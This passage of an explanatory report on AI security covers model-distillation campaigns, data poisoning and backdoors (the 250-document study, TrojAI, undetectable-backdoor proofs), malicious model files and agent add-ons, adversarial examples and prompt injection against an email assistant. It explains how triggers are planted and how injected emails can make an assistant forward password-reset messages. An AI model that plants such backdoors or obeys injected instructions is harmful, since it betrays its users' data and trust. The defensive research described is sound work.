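| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure; bought transcripts |

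Not all of the traffic in these figures was new training material. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

OpenAI described a smaller campaign targeting its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot. It did not say how many attempts worked.

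Some companies collected Claude's answers to other people's questions. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so people there often use resellers known as "transfer stations", some of which save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts and that MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests, including passwords and internal company documents, to Claude and kept the replies for training. If the company with the email assistant had bought its access from such a reseller, its staff's email could now be in another company's training data.

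China has rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the claims as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In July, Moonshot denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it traced accounts through network addresses, request metadata and sometimes confirmation from other companies, but it has not published the records. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot. The US government backed the companies in September with NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which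 names six Chinese firms and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. Not all of its details are reliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Large campaigns probably took place, since two competing companies and three agencies describe similar methods, but the exact counts and attributions are less certain.

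### How much ability the copies gain

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student model learned from them. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but gives no scores.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, did publish scores. They wanted to know whether a company can prevent copying by showing customers only the answer and a short summary of the reasoning. They trained a helper model to fill in the missing steps, using examples from an open model whose reasoning is public. They then gave the helper 10,000 answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173 to collect, and trained small student models on the reconstructed reasoning. These are the percentages that one student, Qwen2.5-7B, got right on a test of competition mathematics (MATH500) and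 a science and mathematics exam (JEEBench):

| Student's training data | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| A weak open model's own reasoning | 63.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, reconstructed with the weak model's help | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek R1's own reasoning | 72.2 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, reconstructed with R1's help | 76.0 | 43.7 |
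| For comparison: GPT-5.4 mini itself | 91.4 | 85.1 |

Training on the answers alone made the student slightly worse, so hiding the reasoning defeats the simplest attack. Reconstructing the reasoning gets around this, but with the weak helper the student gained only 2 to 3 points over its starting score. With R1 as the helper, it gained 15 points on the science exam, but training on R1's own reasoning, which anyone can get without using GPT-5.4 mini, worked equally well. Neither helper improved the student's score on a coding test.

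The experiment was small, though. Raising the number of queries to 15,000 increased the mathematics score to 80.8, and Alibaba's campaign was about 10,000 times larger than that. Zhang and colleagues also expect reconstruction to help most when the teacher is much stronger than any open model, but R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini.

To study how cyber skills transfer, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on coding and defensive security tasks, one on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what a normal user sees. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the other copy did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI sees this as grounds for protecting its models'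 reasoning. The result also suggests that much of what a student can learn is in the text that every customer receives.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the real campaigns improved Kimi, Qwen or GLM. Measuring this would require comparing each model with a version trained without the copied data, and only the Chinese companies could do that.

### Defences at the interface, and who pays for them

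Limiting requests per account is the easiest defence to build and probably the least useful. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, a rate that a programmer using several AI agents might also reach. The July campaign against OpenAI averaged four requests per user over the two busiest days. A limit strict enough to stop either campaign would make the service useless to many honest customers.

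Account checks are meant to limit how many accounts a distiller can use. Anthropic can require suspicious customers to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. Honest customers lose some privacy, and the checks work badly when the distiller uses login details stolen from a real company. Distillers can also replace banned accounts easily. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

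Pattern detection looks at many accounts together. One request for careful data analysis with full reasoning is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of slight variations from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. Anthropic now bans some networks within two hours of a campaign's start. Its filters wrongly flag less than 0.1 percent of honest requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. On a service with 100 million honest requests a day, that could mean up to 100,000 mistakes daily. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that since September 24 the company has charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive. Customers whose honest requests are wrongly blocked could therefore be charged too.

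OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also hide their models' full reasoning. Their services can return it as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. In July, distillers got around this by getting a model that could read a block to write out its contents. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) showed that this worked on models from all three companies. Developers had also published logs containing encrypted blocks, without realising that strangers could recover passwords from the blocks. The companies have since blocked the methods that the researchers reported.

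The repairs seem to have made a large difference. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the company's automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a reduction of about 90 to 99 percent in harvested data, based on early evidence from real traffic.

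Both companies measured their own defences, and their figures cover only stolen reasoning, not ordinary answers or transcripts bought from resellers. Distillers can also switch to copying another company's model. According to anonymous sources cited in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's changes pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards GPT-6 Astra, though nobody has published technical evidence for this.

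Customers also can't read the full reasoning to see where an answer went wrong. Anthropic stops new programming accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, because distillers used such edits to expose the reasoning. Developers whose software made these edits for innocent reasons, such as shortening a long conversation, have to rewrite it.

The last option is to make the outputs less useful for training. Adding enough noise to token scores would stop the last-layer attack, but it would also make the scores less useful to customers. A safe amount is harder to find for text. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it, which is arguably worse than a refusal because the customer might rely on them. Altering only the reasoning doesn't help against reconstruction,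 which works from the answers, and a company can't sell its answers if it makes them wrong.

### Why nobody can prove a limit

If a module signs messages with a secret key and its signature method is well designed, cryptographers can prove that someone who has seen signatures on any messages they choose still can't sign a new message, as long as a certain mathematical problem is hard. That assumption may turn out to be false, but engineers know they are relying on it.

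AI services have no such guarantee, partly because a good solution to one algebra problem helps a student solve the next, while a signature on one message doesn't help anyone sign another. The same property makes a model's answers useful to customers and for training, so a designer can't remove it without losing the product. The proposed secure weight module wouldn't prevent this kind of copying, because it would still answer a distiller's questions.

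Counting bits gives a crude minimum for how much output an exact copy would require. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so if the weights can't be compressed, an exact copy would need at least 480 billion tokens of answers. Alibaba's campaign would have reached that total at about 3,200 tokens per exchange. Even with that many tokens, it might not be possible to work out the weights, and a distiller doesn't need an exact copy. A useful guarantee would have to limit how good a student model can become after a given number of answers, and nobody knows how to prove such a limit for a modern language model.

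### Is distillation a security problem?

Critics see the dispute over distillation as a commercial one. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report, notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. The American complaints are mostly about customers who broke their contracts by using a model's answers to build a competitor. The companies' own record makes it harder to sympathise with them. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had trained its models on pirated books (Fortune, 2026).

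Anthropic and OpenAI answer that a copy can acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A student model trained on harmless programming answers may also get better at breaking into computers, and its owner can give it to anyone. Anthropic adds that distillation weakens US controls on chip exports, because it lets Chinese companies catch up with less computing power of their own.

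A company that trains a model entirely from its own data can also leave out safeguards, so their absence from distilled models is a weaker argument than it first appears. But distillation can change how soon such a model exists and who can build it. If it saves a capable company a few weeks, the loss is mainly commercial, but if it gives dangerous skills to groups that couldn't otherwise have developed them for years, it is clearly a security problem. The published experiments are too small to show which case is closer to the truth, and both companies have a financial interest in the more alarming answer.

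Governments can act against the methods without settling this. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaigns used stolen credit cards and stolen access keys, and sent Chinese companies' private data to an American company without telling the Chinese companies.

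## Poisoned data, hidden backdoors and the model supply chain

In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen examples in the training data to change what the model learns. The usual aim is to create a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the third attack on the email assistant, the trigger was an odd phrase that made the model treat an email as coming from the boss.

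### How examples plant a trigger

Suppose the assistant adds up scores for the words in an email and obeys the email if the total is above zero. A typical email from an outsider scores −3. The phrase "amber lantern" starts at 0 because the training data doesn't connect it with anything. The attacker publishes pages in which assistants obey emails containing the phrase, and each page that the developer trains on raises the phrase's score by 0.02.

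| Poisoned pages | Score of the phrase | Outsider's email without it | Outsider's email with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 100 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 250 | 5 | −3 | +2 |

The toy model shows why ordinary tests miss a backdoor, although a real language model has no single score for a phrase. Emails without the phrase score the same before and after the attack, so the developer could test 100,000 of them and see no change. Guessing the phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. Adding a million clean pages to the training data doesn't lower the phrase's score either, because none of them contain it.

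### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew. One earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the data, which would be about 155,000 documents of typical length for a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or twice that amount. The team scattered 100,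 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text, and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

According to Anthropic, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the backdoor made the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team tested each model on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. A rise of 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down.

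The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 percent of the largest's. If the attack had required a constant share of the training text, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

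Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed training Pythia, an open model, with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

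The study leaves out the parts of an attack that matter most in practice. Gibberish is easy to measure but does little harm, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or safety guardrails. The largest model was also small by current standards. Most importantly, the team didn't check whether a backdoor from the main training run survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The German backdoor faded slowly with further training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how the team had planted it.

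Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data at all, rather than getting in many documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. But this isn't hard for everyone. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the Wikipedia text that developers train on, and Pliny the Liberator got text into DeepSeek's training data just by posting it in public code repositories.

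Filtering is less useful than it sounds because the number of poisoned pages an attacker needs is nearly constant. If a filter removes 90 percent of poisoned pages, the attacker has to plant 2,500 instead of 250, which is still manageable.

### TrojAI's blind tests

A developer who can't vet every page of training data, or a company that buys a model, may prefer to inspect the finished model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether this works. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results.

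NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models did jobs such as recognising traffic signs, detecting malware and answering questions, and the largest had 9 billion weights. Competing teams received some labelled models for practice, then sent NIST their detectors in software containers. NIST ran the detectors without network access on models the teams had never seen, so nobody could study the test models by hand. It kept another set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test. In later rounds the teams had far fewer practice models, sometimes one clean and one trojaned.

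The main score was the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The teams settled on two methods. One, weight analysis, calculates statistics about a model's weights, such as their average and spread, and trains a classifier to recognise patterns associated with trojans. It is fast and doesn't require running the model. But it usually needs a collection of similar models already known to be clean or trojaned, and it works less well on larger models, because they can spread a backdoor across many tiny weight changes instead of a few conspicuous ones.

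Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For a traffic-sign classifier, the detector might start with a blank patch and repeatedly adjust its colours so that the classifier labels more stop signs as speed limits. If a small patch ends up changing nearly every answer, the detector flags the model as suspicious. This takes far more computing. In one round, the rules allowed 10 minutes per model, while several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours. A Purdue University team cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early.

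| Job of the tested models | One team's weight analysis | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigating a simple game | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Navigating a randomised version | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Detecting Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Generating text (language models) | Not listed | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models. But a detector built for one kind of model often failed on another, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it.

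### Perfect scores and a "security crisis"

The perfect score for language models seems to conflict with the report's executive summary, which calls these models a security crisis. The discrepancy comes from how the best detector worked and what it had to find.

Text triggers are hard to reconstruct because words, unlike colours, can't be adjusted gradually. The Purdue team therefore searched for the attacker's intended response instead. Suppose a backdoor makes the model write "Click this link for more information". The model has memorized that sentence, so it tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. The detector tries each word in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

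This works only if the attacker wants the assistant to output a fixed sentence. A backdoor that makes it forward private mail or write slightly insecure code may produce different words each time. The trigger can vary too. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which the trigger was the topic of computer science, and they warn that the context of a conversation could also be a trigger. They conclude that these models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be computationally feasible.

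The test was also small, with only 12 models, and fairly easy, because every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. The four detectors with perfect scores had widely varying results when the evaluators later tried them on models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If the assistant handles a thousand of the attacker's emails, a trigger that works one time in ten succeeds about a hundred times.

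Watching a model while it runs shows more promise for separating active backdoors from normal behaviour. The evaluators recorded the internal numbers of 40 language models as the models processed text, and looked for a direction in them that distinguished the two. The average score was 0.935, and the signal usually appeared within the first few layers. But they needed the trigger to find the direction, so a defender would first have to discover the backdoor some other way.

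### Natural trojans and removal

Clean models can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognize cows. A model that has learned to associate football pitches with schools may misclassify a military base with a pitch as a school, and an adversary who knew this could build a pitch to disguise a base.

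Trigger inversion can raise a false alarm on a clean model by finding a natural trojan, a patch that fools the model although nobody planted it. To see how similar natural trojans are to planted ones, the evaluators searched for patches that fooled clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers. Excluding patches that reproduced planted triggers, the clean and trojaned classifiers were about equally easy to fool. None of the remaining patches with the size and position used for the planted triggers worked more than 80 percent of the time, whereas the planted triggers nearly always worked. A detector can use this difference to identify planted triggers, but an attacker can evade it by planting a weak one.

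Finding a backdoor doesn't get rid of it. TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal ability kept)

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100 to 60 percent and keeps 90 percent of the model's ability, its fidelity is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. The measure includes retained ability because destroying the model would also remove the backdoor.

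One method for image classifiers scored over 0.9 after training on 288 similar models, half of them trojaned. The best listed result on language models was 0.52, an average that includes clean models, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time afterwards. Another team reduced the triggers' success rate to about 40 percent, but its repaired models scored 25 percent on a four-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing.

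Even a better result wouldn't prove that a model was clean. The evaluators could measure success because they had planted the triggers themselves, but a defender who removes one trigger doesn't know how many remain. This is a large part of why Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

More work might improve TrojAI's detectors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can't make every backdoor detectable, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model to approve loans. The company wants to sell approvals later by telling customers how to change a few unimportant digits in their applications.

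If the bank can only test the model by sending it applications, the argument goes as follows:

1. There are digital signatures that nobody can forge without the secret key, even after seeing many valid ones. This is true if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.
2. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so a neural network can do it.
3. The company trains an honest model and adds a signature checker. The checker treats the unimportant digits as a possible signature on the rest of the application. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer.
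4. The honest and altered models therefore differ only on applications with valid signatures. If the bank found one without the key, it would have forged a signature, which contradicts the first premise.

An engineer who opened the network might notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. They have a different construction for a bank that can inspect all the weights and training data:

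1. Some training methods choose a layer of random numbers at the start and never change it. In one of them, called random Fourier features, the model combines the input with these numbers, feeds the results into cosine waves, and adds up the waves using trained weights. A positive total means yes.
2. The company replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but share a secret pattern. Adding a small key to any input then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign.
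3. Reversing every wave reverses the total, and so the answer.
4. Telling the company's numbers from random ones means solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Mathematicians have shown that this is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices.

Suppose a loan application puts three waves at 0.60, 0.95 and 0.30 of a cycle, where their heights are −0.81, 0.95 and −0.31. With trained weights of 2, 1 and 1, the weighted total is −0.98 and the model refuses the loan. Shifting each wave by half a cycle changes the heights to 0.81, −0.95 and 0.31, so the total becomes 0.98 and the model approves the loan.

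The company can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random number generator, while running the agreed training program on the agreed data. However, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. The proof also covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. Developers of language models go on to adjust all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that.

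The bank can try to disable a backdoor without finding it by adding random noise to each application and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can make larger changes, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved any of the assumptions, but the one about signatures looks safe. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 seem to affect particular methods such as P-256. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction works with essentially any signature method, so the company could switch to a hash-based one, which the NSA still approves for firmware.

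Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 makes the lattice assumption somewhat less secure than it was in 2022. But the bank would need a quantum computer to run it, and the algorithm concerns only one family of lattice problems, while Goldwasser and colleagues rely on the difficulty of lattice problems in general. Their version for another simple type of network instead assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster of connected points in a random graph. This is probably the weakest of the three assumptions, since no widely used cryptography depends on it.

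### What a poisoner can't hide

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model, but an attacker who only posts web pages has much less control. In October, Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the attacker can't make that rule impossible for a defender to work out.

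The proof is that when a training run picks up the trigger rule from examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training to get an equally accurate trigger detector.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret behind the trigger was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when the secret was a cryptographically hard rule.

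However, the defender needs correctly labelled inputs both with and without the trigger. A company may have some after an attack, but not before the first one. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the wording of the poisoned examples to the secret instead of relying on the labels. The proof is still useful for deciding what to guard, because the backdoors whose secrecy has been proven require control of the training run, its random numbers or the finished weights, and ordinary security can restrict access to all three.

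### Malicious files and add-ons

A company building an email assistant may start with an open model from a public site, possibly fine-tuned by a stranger, and then add software libraries and tools written by others. An attacker can tamper with any of these, often without knowing anything about machine learning.

Model files can contain malware. Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that can include instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose files opened a connection to an attacker's machine. The attacker had damaged the files so that Hugging Face's scanner failed to flag them, but the malicious instructions came before the damage and still ran. The safetensors format avoids this problem because it holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but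 it doesn't protect against backdoors, which are stored in those numbers.

Add-ons for agents are at least as risky, because they run with the agent's permissions. In September 2025 another security company, Koi Security, reported on postmark-mcp, an add-on that let AI agents send email. It worked properly for 15 versions, but the next version added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to its developer. If the email assistant had used this version, all its outgoing mail would have leaked even though the model worked correctly.

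In February 2026 Koi Security checked 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and found that 341 (about 12 percent) were malicious. Many told users to install a supposedly necessary program that stole passwords. Attackers have used similar tricks in browser extensions and code packages for years. The usual precautions also apply to agent add-ons: approving them before anyone installs them, fixing the version, and reviewing each update before accepting it.

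### What a signature can show

A publisher can sign a model the way firmware is signed, by hashing every file and signing the list of hashes. If anyone later changes even one weight, verification fails.

Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. On models with up to 6 billion weights, the backdoor often worked nearly every time and barely affected normal performance. An attacker could download a popular model, edit it and upload it under a similar name. Checking the copy against the original publisher's signature would reveal the edit, because the two wouldn't match. But the attacker could sign the copy with their own key, so users have to check who signed a model as well as whether the signature is valid.

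A model that was poisoned before it was signed still passes verification, because the signature shows only that the weights are the ones the publisher released. If the 250 poisoned documents were in the training data, or an employee altered the training code, the publisher has signed the backdoor along with the rest of the model.

A provenance record lists the earlier models a model was built from, the datasets and code that went into it, and the people or systems that ran each step. The record makes a known backdoor much easier to deal with, though it can't reveal an unknown one. If someone discovers poisoned pages in a public dataset, a developer with good records can look up every model trained on it, including those fine-tuned from an affected model, instead of having to suspect all of their models.

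### Attesting the training run

Customers still have to trust that a publisher's provenance record is accurate. *Laminator* (2024) describes a way to support the record with hardware by training the model inside a trusted execution environment. A program in that environment hashes the training data, settings, model architecture and finished weights, and the hardware signs the hashes together. A customer can then verify that the model came from that data without seeing the data, which may be private.

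In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan reports that the overhead was at most 0.32 percent for training. For comparison, Asokan cites a purely cryptographic proof that takes about 15 minutes per training step. But *Laminator* used Intel's older SGX technology and could handle only small classifiers. Its successor, PAL\*M, uses NVIDIA's H100 and works with language models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

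Large datasets usually stay on an ordinary disk outside the protected area, and the program reads their records in random order. An attacker who controls the server could show the program a clean dataset for hashing and then swap some records before training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it reads it, with a method that gives the same final result in any order. This added 5.66 percent to training time. Checking a property of the whole dataset, such as how many records come from each group of people, took 68 percent longer, but the developer needs to do that only once per dataset.

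Developers also clean and reformat their data before training, so the hash of the training data won't match the hash of the published dataset. PAL\*M adds a separate attestation for this preprocessing, which links the two hashes.

Attested training could also block the backdoor that depends on rigged random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that one honest server is enough. The hardware could then attest that the training program used them. This suits a customer who knows what program to run and is only renting the machines. It helps a bank much less if the bank hires the company for its expertise, because the company then chooses the program too. The customer also has to trust the hardware, and an attacker who extracted a signing key, as in TEE.fail, could forge the whole report.

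Even with trustworthy hardware, attestation can verify which data was used to train a model, but not whether that data was poisoned. A dataset with 250 poisoned pages still has a valid hash, so finding those pages requires a separate check of the data.

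## Adversarial inputs and prompt injection

Poisoning requires access to the training data, but an attacker can also leave the model unchanged and choose its inputs. The oldest attack of this kind uses an adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, to cause a model to make a mistake. With images, researchers usually limit how much any pixel may change. The attacker then searches within that limit for the change that raises the model's error the most.

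Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google published the best-known example of an adversarial input in 2014. Their network labelled a photo as a panda with 58 percent confidence. They then changed each pixel by about 1/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to see, and the network labelled the photo a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

Such small changes work because there are so many pixels. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,000 numbers in an image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results to get a score, and labels the image "panda" if the score is above zero. The numbers run from 0 to 1, and this image scores 4. The attacker changes every number by 0.004, about one brightness step, in the direction that lowers the score. Each change subtracts 0.00004, but together they subtract 6, so the score drops to −2. Random changes of the same size would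 mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.015, so ordinary noise almost never has this effect.

The same arithmetic gives the defender a guarantee. A change of up to 0.0027 per number can lower the total by at most 4, so no smaller change can flip this answer, whatever the attacker tries. Researchers call this a certificate. Real networks are too complicated for such a simple sum, but adding random noise, as the bank could do with its loan applications, gets around that. In this version, called randomised smoothing, the most common label among many noisy copies of the image wins. If a share *p* of the copies get that label, no change smaller than this radius can overturn it:

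radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and 90 percent of the copies agreeing, the radius is 0.64. The radius applies to the change across the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values.

In 2022 a team led by Nicholas Carlini used this approach to certify 71 percent of the images in a standard test at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,000 numbers, alters each one by about a third of a brightness step. A sticker that alters 1,000 of the numbers by 0.5 each makes a change of size 16 or so, which the certificate doesn't cover. Better methods can enlarge the radius, but no certificate covers changes larger than its radius.

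Defences without certificates have a poor record. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break image defences published at top conferences. They make an exception for training in which an attack algorithm keeps producing new adversarial examples against the current version of the model. This does protect the model, but only against the kinds of input change used in training.

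A limit on the size of the change makes little sense for the email assistant, because someone who emails it can write whatever they like, at any length, without staying close to a harmless original.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In the fifth attack on the email assistant, an outsider sent a message instructing it to find and forward password-reset emails. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the assistant and only writes text that it will later read. The text can be in a web page, a calendar invitation or a code comment. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), researchers found in 2025 that an attack called EchoLeak could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

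Jailbreaking uses many of the same tricks as prompt injection, but the attacker is the user, who is usually the victim in prompt injection. For example, a user might talk a model into explaining how to make a weapon, against its developer's wishes. In an intermediate case, which OpenAI calls direct prompt injection, a customer types instructions meant to override those of the business that runs the chatbot.

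A developer can ban a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but the outsider who emailed the assistant has no account to ban. Training the model to refuse dangerous topics doesn't help much against the outsider either, since forwarding an email isn't dangerous in itself.

### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly 30 years. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks:

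`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ann'`

An attacker types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. It then returns every customer whose name is x or for whom a equals a, which is all of them.

A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the command with a placeholder for the customer's name, so the database determines what the command does before it receives the name. It then searches for a customer named `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none. This works for any input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

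In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that prompt injection may never have a similar remedy, even though security engineers who know this history tend to expect one. He argues that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

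Developers mark the parts of a prompt, for example by putting special tokens around the operator's instructions and making sure that no email contains those tokens. But the model processes these tokens as input, like the rest of the prompt. Training makes it more likely to follow the marked instructions than text in an email, and no separate mechanism enforces the difference. Developers also can't stop an email from influencing the output, because the assistant must use the email's content to summarise it.

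Even a perfect boundary wouldn't prevent every attack, because the assistant is sometimes supposed to follow instructions in an email. For example, an employee might ask it to deal with a list of tasks that a colleague sent. The assistant then has to work out which instructions the employee would want it to follow, and an attacker can try to mislead it about that.

David C therefore prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The usual kind can be fixed, but he thinks that with language models organisations can only lower the chance of an attack and limit the damage, for example by restricting the model's permissions. He suggests that a language model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

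He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases but most had not yet protected themselves. Developers changed their habits only after about a decade of break-ins, even though a complete remedy existed.

This argument is about how current models are built and doesn't show how often an attack will work. Researchers have to find that out by testing.

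### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers have proposed many defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, but have usually tested them on a fixed set of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, thought such tests provided very little information, because an attacker who meets a defence will try something else. In October 2025 they published the results of testing 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

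Each of their attacks repeats a loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each came to working, keeps the promising ones and uses them to propose better ones. The team ran this loop in four ways:

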